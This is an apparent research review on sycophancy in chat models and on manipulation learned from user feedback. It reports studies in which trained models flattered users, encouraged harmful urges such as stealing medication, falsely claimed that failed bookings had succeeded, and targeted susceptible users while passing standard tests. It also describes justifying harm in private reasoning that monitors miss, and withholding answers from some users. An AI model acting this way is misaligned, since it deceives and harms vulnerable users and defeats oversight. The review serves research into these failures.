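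Contrary to what Cheng, Sieh and colleagues had predicted, steering a model to treat the user as wanting objectivity made its advice more indirect. They suggest that steering a model away from this assumption makes it more opinionated and therefore blunter. These models may also treat "objective" as something like "balanced", and a balanced reply to the driver would avoid saying who was wrong.

Steering had little effect on factual sycophancy. Steering with most probes made no significant difference to how often a model dropped a correct answer after the user suggested a wrong one. Steering towards objectivity made models do this more often, and also made them worse at correcting false beliefs about cancer in patients' questions. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues point out that changing an assumption about the user can't supply medical knowledge the model lacks. They also scored the trivia answers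 by matching text patterns, which may have added errors.

They don't treat the steering results as conclusive, because some unidentified factor could lie behind both the assumption and the reply, or the probes may have learned features of language that go along with the assumption. For instance, the "wants emotional support" direction might only represent warm language. Adding it would then make replies warmer without changing anything the model represents about the user.

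Two details make this worry more serious. Of the 63 probes, 45 learned to predict scores written by a different model, not the steered model's own account of the user. And if steering changed what the model assumed, its stated scores should have moved too, but they moved as expected for only 32 of the 63 probes. Steering directly against sycophancy, however, damaged the replies much more, cutting their score from a reward model by over half in the worst case, compared with about a tenth for assumption steering. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues take this as a sign that the assumptions come before the sycophancy. The result would also fit if assumption steering used a direction for warm language that happened to do less damage.

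### What people expect from a machine

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues propose that an expectation gap explains why models assume people want reassurance. In their account, people expect comfort when they ask a friend a question but information when they ask a machine the same question, and models have learned from conversations between people.

They asked one group of people what kind of support the writer of a question was mainly seeking. Another group had to imagine putting the question to an AI system and say what kind of support they would mainly expect. Both groups chose between information, reassurance and empathy. The table shows how many chose reassurance or empathy:

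| Questions | Human condition | AI condition |
|---|---|---|
| 48 questions written to seek validation implicitly | 94% | 58% |
| 50 r/AmITheAsshole posts | 68% | 54% |

For 48 matching questions that asked plainly for an assessment, the groups hardly differed. The answer was "information" about 80 per cent of the time in the human condition and 77 per cent in the AI condition.

The two conditions differ in what people were asked, as well as in who receives the question. One group judged what somebody else was seeking, while the other said what they themselves would expect to get. A person could badly want comfort from a chatbot and still expect a list of considerations. A further test used closer wording, asking annotators to judge the intentions behind either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". Annotators again saw more demand for information and practical help in the AI condition,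 but Cheng, Sieh and colleagues do not report that they saw less demand for validation.

Reassurance is still a reasonable guess even if the gap is taken at face value, because more than half of the answers in the AI condition were reassurance or empathy. A model that assumed everyone who sent these questions wanted one or the other would be right more often than wrong, and its mistakes would mainly be about the other 42 to 46 per cent.

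The inference from the gap to human conversation is even weaker, because people don't respond to these questions as models do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. On r/AmITheAsshole posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. A model that had copied those readers would have told the writers they were in the wrong.

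Those readers were strangers, though. According to the 2025 preprint of that study, its other human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, who may be blunter than friends. But private talk between friends is presumably scarce in training data, which contains a great deal of Reddit. A narrower version of the idea is still possible, in which models learned from human conversation to recognize when someone wants comfort, but learned elsewhere to provide it.

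### When flattery appears in training

The older and more popular explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to flatter because people approve of it, so it should appear when developers train on people's preferences. If models instead learned flattery directly from human conversation, base models should already show it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reviews the early evidence. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that larger models more often repeat back a user's preferred answer. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five assistants, and that people and reward models often prefer a well-written sycophantic reply.

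Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked when the behavior appears. They tested three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each stage of training. Their tests measured how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions (where 50 per cent is neutral), or was socially sycophantic on ELEPHANT. All figures are percentages:

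| Test | Model | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Echoes opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
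| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Social sycophancy was lowest in the base models and rose by 27 to 35 points by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Of the behaviors measured by the ELEPHANT score, comforting and indirect replies became much more common with fine-tuning, but the base models already accepted users' framing.

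Base models are trained most purely to predict people's words, yet they are the least socially sycophantic. This counts against the idea that models flatter users because they learned to predict them. Social sycophancy jumps at a later training stage, where developers usually mask the user's turns so that the model isn't trained to predict them. SmolLM3's developers did this. The jump looks more like the result of training on warm, agreeable assistant replies.

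However, base models are hard to compare with chat models. Yang and colleagues gave the base models a plain question-and-answer prompt and had to discard incoherent replies. A base model might also continue such a prompt in the voice of a stern columnist, which would show little about how the model itself would treat a user.

The results also don't rule out training for approval as a cause of sycophancy. Developers often use stronger chat models to write their fine-tuning data, and those models have already had preference training. The open models may therefore have learned to seek approval from that data. Yang and colleagues also compared the preferred and rejected replies in the preference data, using a direction in the activations that separates sycophantic answers from others. The preferred replies scored higher on this measure for all three models. Commercial developers may also rely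 much more on approval, and OpenAI's withdrawal of a flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests that this can lead to serious sycophancy.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, found a similar jump in other models. On advice questions, Gemma-2-9B's validation score was 0.04 for the base model and 0.58 for the chat model. These scores seem to be differences from the human rate, since a few are negative. To look for the cause of the jump, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features connected with speaking to someone rather than continuing a text.

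Base and chat models were about equally good at working out who was being spoken to in a group conversation, but steering these features changed sycophancy reliably only in the chat models. Sycophancy moved significantly in the expected direction in 58 of 60 comparisons in the Gemma chat model and in none of 32 in the base model. Models seem to learn to recognize a listener during pretraining and to connect that recognition to flattery during later training. This fits the narrower version of the idea about human conversation, in which a model learns to recognize something about people at one stage and what to do about it at another.

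Gemma base models fine-tuned with a chat template that named the human "John" instead of "user" were no more sycophantic to John than to people with names they had not seen in that position. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced most of the sycophancy. This shows that a model can flatter people in general without treating any particular person differently. It doesn't rule out a model of the user, because a name carries very little information about what a person wants.

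### Opinions, credentials and phrasing

A rival explanation for factual sycophancy also involves a user model. The chat model may defer because it treats the user as a reliable source, regardless of what it assumes the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompts that reduced this trust also reduced sycophancy. If trust fully explained factual sycophancy, the model should defer more to a professor's wrong answer than to a beginner's.

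A user's claimed expertise hardly changes how often a model accepts the user's wrong answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven models of about 7 billion parameters multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Some prompts included a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the suggested answer was always wrong. The models chose that answer 63.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. When the user also claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate student or an expert, each model's rate varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points.

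Wang and colleagues examined whether the models' activations reflected users' claimed expertise. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts claiming intermediate and expert knowledge produced almost identical activations in the last layer, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Beginner prompts were slightly less similar to the others, at 0.90 to 0.93. This model would represent the novice and the expert from the earlier example in nearly the same way, at least when they state their expertise and it has to reply with a single letter. Expertise that shows in how someone writes could have a different effect.

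Wang and colleagues also traced how the preferred answer develops from layer to layer. In the early layers, Llama's preferences look alike with and without the user's opinion. Around layer 19 of 32 they separate, and the model starts to prefer the user's answer. The researchers describe this as an override of the model's knowledge. To test the cause, they took a run with the opinion and replaced its activations with those from a run without it, which reduced sycophancy by 36 per cent. But they made the swap in the last layer, where the activations nearly amount to the answer, so the result adds little evidence about where the override happens.

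Agreement was 13.6 per cent higher on average when the user wrote "I believe" than when the prompt attributed the same opinion to someone else with "they believe". Simply mentioning the letter B should have the same effect whoever holds the opinion, so something about the opinion being the user's own increases agreement.

Phrasing has a large effect on sycophancy even when no answer is strictly correct. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote questions about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, then rewrote each as statements with the same content. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no sycophancy on the questions, but scored 24 percentage points higher for sycophancy on the statements. "I am convinced" produced more sycophancy than "I believe", which produced more than a plain statement. First-person phrasing again produced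 more sycophancy than third-person phrasing.

UK AISI thinks models infer how committed the user is and agree more with committed users. The structured scores from Cheng, Sieh and colleagues fit this interpretation. The average score for wanting validation was 0.16 when the user asked only a trivia question and 0.49 when the user added a wrong guess. The models did not rate the guess highly, giving these users only 0.25 for being right. They seem to treat a stated opinion as a sign that the user wants agreement.

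A simpler reading is that models have learned that people usually acknowledge statements and answer questions. One of UK AISI's remedies favors this reading. Telling a model to rephrase the user's statement as a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The user's original words, with any evidence of commitment, were still in the prompt, and only the task had changed. Asking a question doesn't fully prevent sycophancy, though. The posts on r/AmITheAsshole all ask one, and models still side with the posters about half the time.

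### What a user model can explain

A user model represents one particular user, so it is better at explaining why replies differ between messages than why they are flattering overall. It can explain why a hurt friend gets more comfort than a trivia player, why "I am convinced" gets more agreement than "is it true that", and why steering towards emotional support makes replies more validating. However, learned responses to wording could produce the same differences without a user model.

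A chat model's picture of its user poorly explains its general level of flattery, which rises sharply during supervised fine-tuning and stays the same when the listener's name changes. A developer who corrected the model's picture of each user might still find it too agreeable to all of them. That picture also does little to explain why models accept doubtful premises, which base models already do, or why they agree with wrong answers, which they do about as often when the user claims expertise.

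A direct test would keep a user's question the same and change only the evidence about what the user wants. The tenant might have asked for a blunt verdict on an earlier dispute in one version of the conversation and for a kind word about it in the other. If the model gave the same soothing answer about the floor in both versions, its assumptions about the user would not explain why the answer was soothing.

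### How recent models score

Recent models show little sycophancy on simple factual tests. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions in the style of Sharma and colleagues. It found no sycophancy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, prompting method and question type. On ten r/AmITheAsshole posts, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the writer's framing half the time under a standard reasoning prompt. That sample is very small, but larger tests also show that social sycophancy has lasted longer. Ye and colleagues note that GPT-5 remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, although OpenAI had reported changes to reduce sycophancy.

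The broadest comparison is in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Each request mentioned which way the user was leaning. The chatbot in their own experiment clearly favored the user's side, and the 102 models were, on average, about as sycophantic. Newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

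### What sycophantic replies do to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from r/AmITheAsshole, in which readers had judged the writer to be wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behavior. In the third, they spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. All of them rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows the effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other:

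| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Own dispute, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief in being right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects are smaller for people's own disputes, but still considerable for one short conversation. The endorsement mattered, but a warm, humanlike tone made no significant difference to either outcome, and neither did telling people that the reply came from a person. Participants also wrote to the other party in the dispute, and 50 per cent of those who had received sycophantic replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the others.

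Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back. This is the strongest reason to keep the approval explanation, because a company that trained on such ratings would reward flattery.

Every participant received either endorsement or criticism, so the experiments can't show whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot at all. Conlon and Schwardmann included that comparison. Each of their 1,500 participants made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one.

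The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's side than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82 per cent expected the opposite. A chatbot that favors the user's side can still mention a fact or an objection that the user had missed, and users may have learned to discount its agreement.

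The two studies agree about the effect of adding sycophancy. When Conlon and Schwardmann prompted the AI to be more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still left them no further apart than having no AI. The studies disagree about whether people like the added sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. People may prefer support to criticism without wanting more flattery than they already get.

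The subject matter probably accounts for some of the difference too. An argument against an investment does little to hurt the user's pride, while an argument that they treated a friend badly may be hard to accept even when it is right. In a personal dispute, the model also gets only one side of the story, so it can offer fewer independent facts. Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore more reassuring about a tenant deciding how to invest a recovered deposit than about one deciding whether to apologize to the landlord.

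## Training on users' reactions and the risk of manipulation

A chat model can flatter all its users in the same way without representing anything about them. If it does represent what each user is like, it can treat them differently. This becomes dangerous when developers also reward the model for users' reactions, because it can then learn which users a tactic works on and use the tactic only on them.

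Suppose users score each reply from 0 to 10. An honest reply gets a 6 from everyone. A reply that encourages a bad decision gets a 9 from susceptible users, who are 2 percent of the total, and a 2 from everyone else. A model that can't tell users apart would average 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.14 with the harmful reply, so training favors honesty. A model that can tell them apart perfectly would average 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 6 = 6.06 by giving the harmful reply only to susceptible users, slightly more than the 6 it would get for being honest with everyone.

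Usually the model will have only a probability p that a user is susceptible. The harmful reply then pays if

9p + 2(1 − p) > 6

which means that p must exceed 4/7, or about 57 per cent. Starting from 2 per cent, the model needs evidence that is about 65 times as likely to come from a susceptible user as from anyone else. Four unrelated cues, each four times as common among susceptible users, would be enough, and three would fall just short. If half of all users were susceptible, a single cue would do. The danger therefore depends on how many people reward harmful replies and on how clearly their messages give them away.

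The risk of manipulation also depends on who rates the replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on annotators in general. Users who rate their own conversations have already revealed something about themselves while chatting, so the model could learn to tailor its tactics to them.

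### Thumbs up and thumbs down

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

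This evidence is valuable because it comes from real users of a commercial model, but it can't isolate the cause, since the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment. It doesn't say whether the model flattered some users more than others. The most relevant detail it gives is that memory of the user sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that memory increased sycophancy broadly.

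Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version liked it, while some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and launched the update based on the users' response. But the user trial was a poor independent check because it relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had started to use as a reward in training the update. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over behavior problems even when the metrics are good.

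In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. For example, a tenant who is told "you did nothing wrong" by a chat model can click thumbs up within seconds, long before sending the landlord an angry letter and getting an answer.

### The user's next message

Ratings require a click, but any conversation that continues contains a reaction. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train on the user's next message. They show the model the conversation again with that message added, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer. Then they measure how much the addition changes the probability of each token in the original reply:

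Aᵢ = log [ p(yᵢ | x, o, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) / p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) ]

Here x is the conversation up to the reply, yᵢ is the reply's i-th token, and o is the user's next message. Training makes tokens with a positive A more likely and tokens with a negative A less likely.

In their example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user objects, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose, with invented numbers, that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.88 and lowers that of the comma after it from 0.60 to 0.03. Then A is log(0.88/0.80) = 0.10 for "YES" and log(0.03/0.60) = −3.0 for the comma. Training barely reinforces "YES" but strongly discourages the comma. The probability that the comma loses goes to other continuations, including the marker that ends the reply, so the model is more likely to stop after one word next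 time.

The model takes the user's message as input here and never has to predict it. The method works because the model treats the user's objection as an instruction. If the model treated it only as evidence about what came before, the method would fail. An objection to a long answer usually follows a long answer, so the model would make "YES, water is wet" more probable.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on about 14,000 WildChat conversations, selected because the users' messages contained feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9 to 85.0. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and coding prompts. When trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. When a user changed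 the subject, for instance by asking for 27 × 4 after receiving a draft email, the values of A were close to zero and the model learned almost nothing.

The researchers also used the method to adapt a model to one simulated user, who preferred concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 exchanges, a judge model preferred the adapted model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. A model that trains on one person's reactions doesn't need to work out who is susceptible to manipulation, because training strengthens whatever works on that person.

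In their main benchmarks, Kleine Buening and colleagues test instruction following, writing, mathematics, coding and knowledge, but not manipulation. They do warn that follow-up messages can reward misleading replies and that the method can't separate good lessons from bad ones. If the tenant replied "Thank you, I needed to hear that" to "That's outrageous, you did nothing wrong," the thanks would probably make the soothing words more likely, and training would reinforce them. The researchers show that, under idealized assumptions, the method maximizes the user's hidden reward, whatever that is. People who give up and leave contribute nothing to training, since they send no next message.

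### Simulated reactions

A developer can also predict users' reactions and reward the model for the predictions. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score each candidate reply by the conversation it is likely to lead to. GPT-4o-mini plays the user and continues the conversation from that reply. The score is the average reward R over n such continuations:

score(reply) = (1/n) · Σₖ R(conversation so far, reply, continuation k)

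R = task success − min(λ · tokens, 1) + engagement

They used three continuations and looked two turns ahead. Task success compares the final result with a reference, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The middle term penalizes long conversations, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Another language model scores engagement from 0 to 1.

In one example, the user wants a function that splits a text file into tokens. One reply immediately gives code that also removes common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another first asks what the user needs. A judge that looked only at the next reply rated the code higher because it seemed more complete. The multi-turn score was higher for the question because the simulated user's answer led to code that worked.

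Training Llama-3.1-8B in this way improved its accuracy on hard mathematics problems to 16.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent for the same model with a prompt that told it to be proactive. It passed 13.0 per cent of coding tasks, compared with 11.0. In a study where 201 people wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time people spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. But on another test, it answered clear questions directly only 72 per cent of the time, down from 90, because it asked for clarification too often.

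Wu and colleagues measured task success, length, engagement and satisfaction, none of which would reveal manipulation. Their tasks have reference answers, which limit the damage flattery can do, because a flattering reply that leaves the mathematics wrong loses points. But when a tenant asks whether they were wrong to refuse to pay, there is no reference answer. Only the length penalty and the engagement score would remain, and a soothing reply could do well on both.

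Looking ahead doesn't have to encourage flattery, though. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", while another praised the trained model for raising things they had never thought of. These are only two comments, but they fit a reward based on both the finished document and the user's mood along the way.

### An experiment on targeting

Williams and colleagues tested directly whether training on users' ratings produces manipulation. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model already trained for safety. In most of their experiments, another copy of the model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second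 before the next round.

| Setting | What the user brings | What the user rewards | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A strong urge to gamble, drink, steal or do something else harmful | Encouragement | Encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, table or ticket, which fails because of an error the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
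| Action advice | Doubts about trying something harmful | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A question that reveals a political opinion | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The original model behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem wonders about taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls the plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices.

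In these first experiments, every user rewarded harmful replies. That is realistic for the booking errors, which users cannot see, but not for therapy talk, where encouragement to steal would alarm many people. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Susceptible users, whose profiles suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The others were independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with the vast majority of the others.

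Targeting is easy when a profile nearly states that the user is gullible, so Williams and colleagues also tried other cues, this time with equal numbers of each kind of user. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for susceptible users and blue for the rest. The model learned to use the color faster than it had learned to use gullibility. They suspect that the word "gullible" at first made the safety-trained model more careful. The model evidently needed only a trait that went along with high ratings for harmful replies, not any idea of vulnerability.

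In the hardest version, both kinds of user began with the same message, and the model could tell them apart only by how they responded. It gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. If the two kinds were equally common, the reward from susceptible users may outweigh the penalty for harmful replies to the others. But if only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, a signal this accurate would raise the probability that a given user was susceptible to just 7 per cent. With the invented scores from the start of this section, honesty would still score higher. The result with 2 per cent therefore depends on profiles that reveal which users are susceptible, and it may not hold when those users are both rare and hard to recognize.

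### Safeguards that failed

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by adding ordinary safety examples to each round of training. This had little effect even when these examples made up three quarters of the data.

The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before the model could train on them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model mainly changed tactics. It stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage people from booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini could see the booking errors and was told to treat hiding them as deception, but it still failed to reject many of these conversations.

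Standard tests were also poor at finding the problem. The model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no worse than the original on published tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests contain nothing to suggest that the user is susceptible, so they don't trigger the behavior. Adding safety examples to training improved some scores, but the model still encouraged harmful urges in therapy conversations. Judge models could recognize the more blatant replies, but only in conversations like those used in training, which an outside tester would not normally have.

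When the researchers asked the trained model to reason privately before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, though they had not rewarded such reasoning in training. Someone who monitored the reasoning for signs of bad intent could therefore miss most of the harm.

### What simulated users can show

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Researchers have known since the telephone booking systems of 2005 that a policy can exploit the quirks of its simulated user and then fail with other users.

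*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* measures this problem in chat models. Its researchers trained copies of a small Qwen assistant with different simulated users. One copy practised with a language model told to play a user. Its score with that simulated user rose from 68.5 to 88.5, but when 283 people compared assistants on writing tasks, they preferred it to the untrained assistant only 51 per cent of the time. Another copy practised with a simulator fine-tuned on real users' messages, and people preferred it to the untrained assistant 58 per cent of the time. Training with a role-played user can still produce an assistant that satisfies real people, as Wu and colleagues found, but their reward also checked the result against a reference.

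The users in the manipulation experiments were role-played too, so the tactics that the model learned may not work on people. For example, Llama might give a 9 to a reply that praises stealing medication, but the same reply might horrify almost any pharmacist. Real users presumably also rate replies less often and less consistently than a simulator, which scores every reply. Williams and colleagues concede that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, such as a booking tool that always fails.

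This objection applies less to the targeting result, which requires only that some recognizable group of people rewards harmful replies. Williams and colleagues argue that such people plausibly exist, even if they are few. OpenAI's experience partly supports this, because an update that users liked in trials also urged people to act on impulse. Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues with real evaluators, in which training on human feedback taught models to convince people that wrong answers were right.

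Critics of training on ratings fear that a policy will learn whatever makes its judge give high scores, whether or not the replies are good. A policy that exploits its simulator has done this. If real users did the judging, training would favor replies that exploit their weaknesses instead of a simulator's. We don't know how quickly a policy would learn to do this, or how often people reveal enough for a model to single them out.

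### Whether knowing the user makes persuasion stronger

Targeting matters more if knowing about a person makes it easier to change their mind. In 2024, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reported that messages ChatGPT tailored to traits such as personality and political orientation affected people's attitudes and intentions in marketing, politics and health.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested personalization in conversation. They had 900 people hold ten-minute debates on topics such as school uniforms, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The table shows how each kind of opponent affected the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with the other side, compared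 with a human opponent who had no personal data:

| Opponent | Change in the odds | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | No |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | No |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | Yes |

Put differently, in pairs of debates where one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal data beat the human 64.4 per cent of the time. The article also concluded that the data had made GPT-4 more persuasive, but this rested on a calculation error. An *Author Correction* (2026) directly compares GPT-4 with and without the data and reports a difference of +48.7 per cent. The confidence interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent, so the data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

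A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found a small benefit from personalization. Its experiments involved 76,977 adults in Britain and 19 models, which argued about 707 political issues. The researchers personalized the arguments by describing the user in the prompt, by fine-tuning on personal data, or by using a reward model that took personal data into account. On average, personalization moved people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point. Prompting the models to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

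The two studies are compatible, because the corrected interval in the debate study easily includes a small benefit. The larger study gives a better estimate of the average effect. Of the trials here, it also comes closest to testing targeting on real people, because its personalized reward model learned which replies changed which users' minds. Personalization added little, at least in political arguments.

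But an average can hide a strong effect on a few people. If personalization moved 2 per cent of participants by 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest, the average would also be 0.43. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but the average alone can't rule it out. Both studies used demographics and political views, which may be poor predictors of whether someone would fall for flattery or give in to pressure when upset.

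Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger effect when they predicted users' reactions without personal data. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. The software then generated at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to change the user's opinion most. This raised the effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations made no significant difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

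### A lonely user who likes warm replies

Manipulation here means influencing someone by exploiting a weakness, in a way they would reject if they knew about it. Suppose a woman has moved to a new city after a divorce, talks to a chatbot most evenings, and rates its warm replies highly. One night she writes that her sister has invited her to dinner, but that they quarrelled about money last time and she may not go.

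The model could answer warmly, remember that she had a job interview that day, and help her think about how to start the conversation with her sister. This is adaptation, and she would probably not mind being told that the model writes this way because she likes it.

The model could also tell her that her sister was entirely to blame for the quarrel. That would be sycophancy, because it has only her side of the story and would be giving up accuracy for her approval.

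Or the model could say that family dinners sound exhausting and that she can always talk to it instead. Suppose training had favored this reply because lonely people give higher ratings when they stay in and chat. The model would then be manipulating her, because it would be using her loneliness to keep her at home, and she would surely object if she knew.

She might give a thumbs up to all three, and a model trained on her ratings would have no reason to prefer the first.

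The categories can overlap. Taking her side flatters her, but it may also keep her away from her sister. In experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, sycophantic replies made people less willing to repair a relationship. The definition concerns the means, not the motive, so it doesn't matter whether the model intended this effect. This is useful because the model in the therapy experiment readily justified its advice as kindness.

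Warmth is the hardest part of the case to judge. Suppose the model is warmer to people who seem lonely because warmth makes them come back more often. Some people would accept this, as they accept that a barman is friendly partly for the tips. Others would feel used. The same woman might give different answers at different times, and if she already depends on the evening chats, she may approve of anything that keeps them going. It would be fairer to ask her before she starts using the chatbot, or after a few weeks away from it.

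The chats might also change what she wants. If they gradually made her lonelier, she would value warm replies more and her ratings would rise. Williams and colleagues distinguish this from the gaming they observed, in which their models exploited the way users already gave feedback. Changing the user so that the feedback improves is closer to tampering. Training that optimizes only one or two turns ahead is unlikely to teach a model to exploit such a slow effect. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training was too unstable to increase the harm much.

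A developer could test for some of this without asking anyone what they would reject. They would send the model the message about the dinner after two chat histories, one from a lonely user and one from a user with plenty of friends. A warmer tone towards the lonely user would be consistent with adaptation. But if the model also gave the lonely user less encouragement to go, even though she probably has more to gain from the dinner, the developer should suspect that training had taught it to take advantage of her.

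## Personalization, stereotypes and memory

In an example from Choi and colleagues, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower to a chat model and later asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The model gives the euro rate, though the user never named a currency. If the user had mentioned Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo, the model would have assumed a Japanese setting. Choi and colleagues describe the model as inferring that the user is French. That guess could easily be wrong, but it would do little harm here, because an American tourist in Paris needs the euro rate too.

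A model's guesses about a user can also lead it to withhold an answer. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, placed short user biographies before multiple-choice questions. Claude 3 Opus declined to answer one user, saying the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village", but answered such questions correctly for other users.

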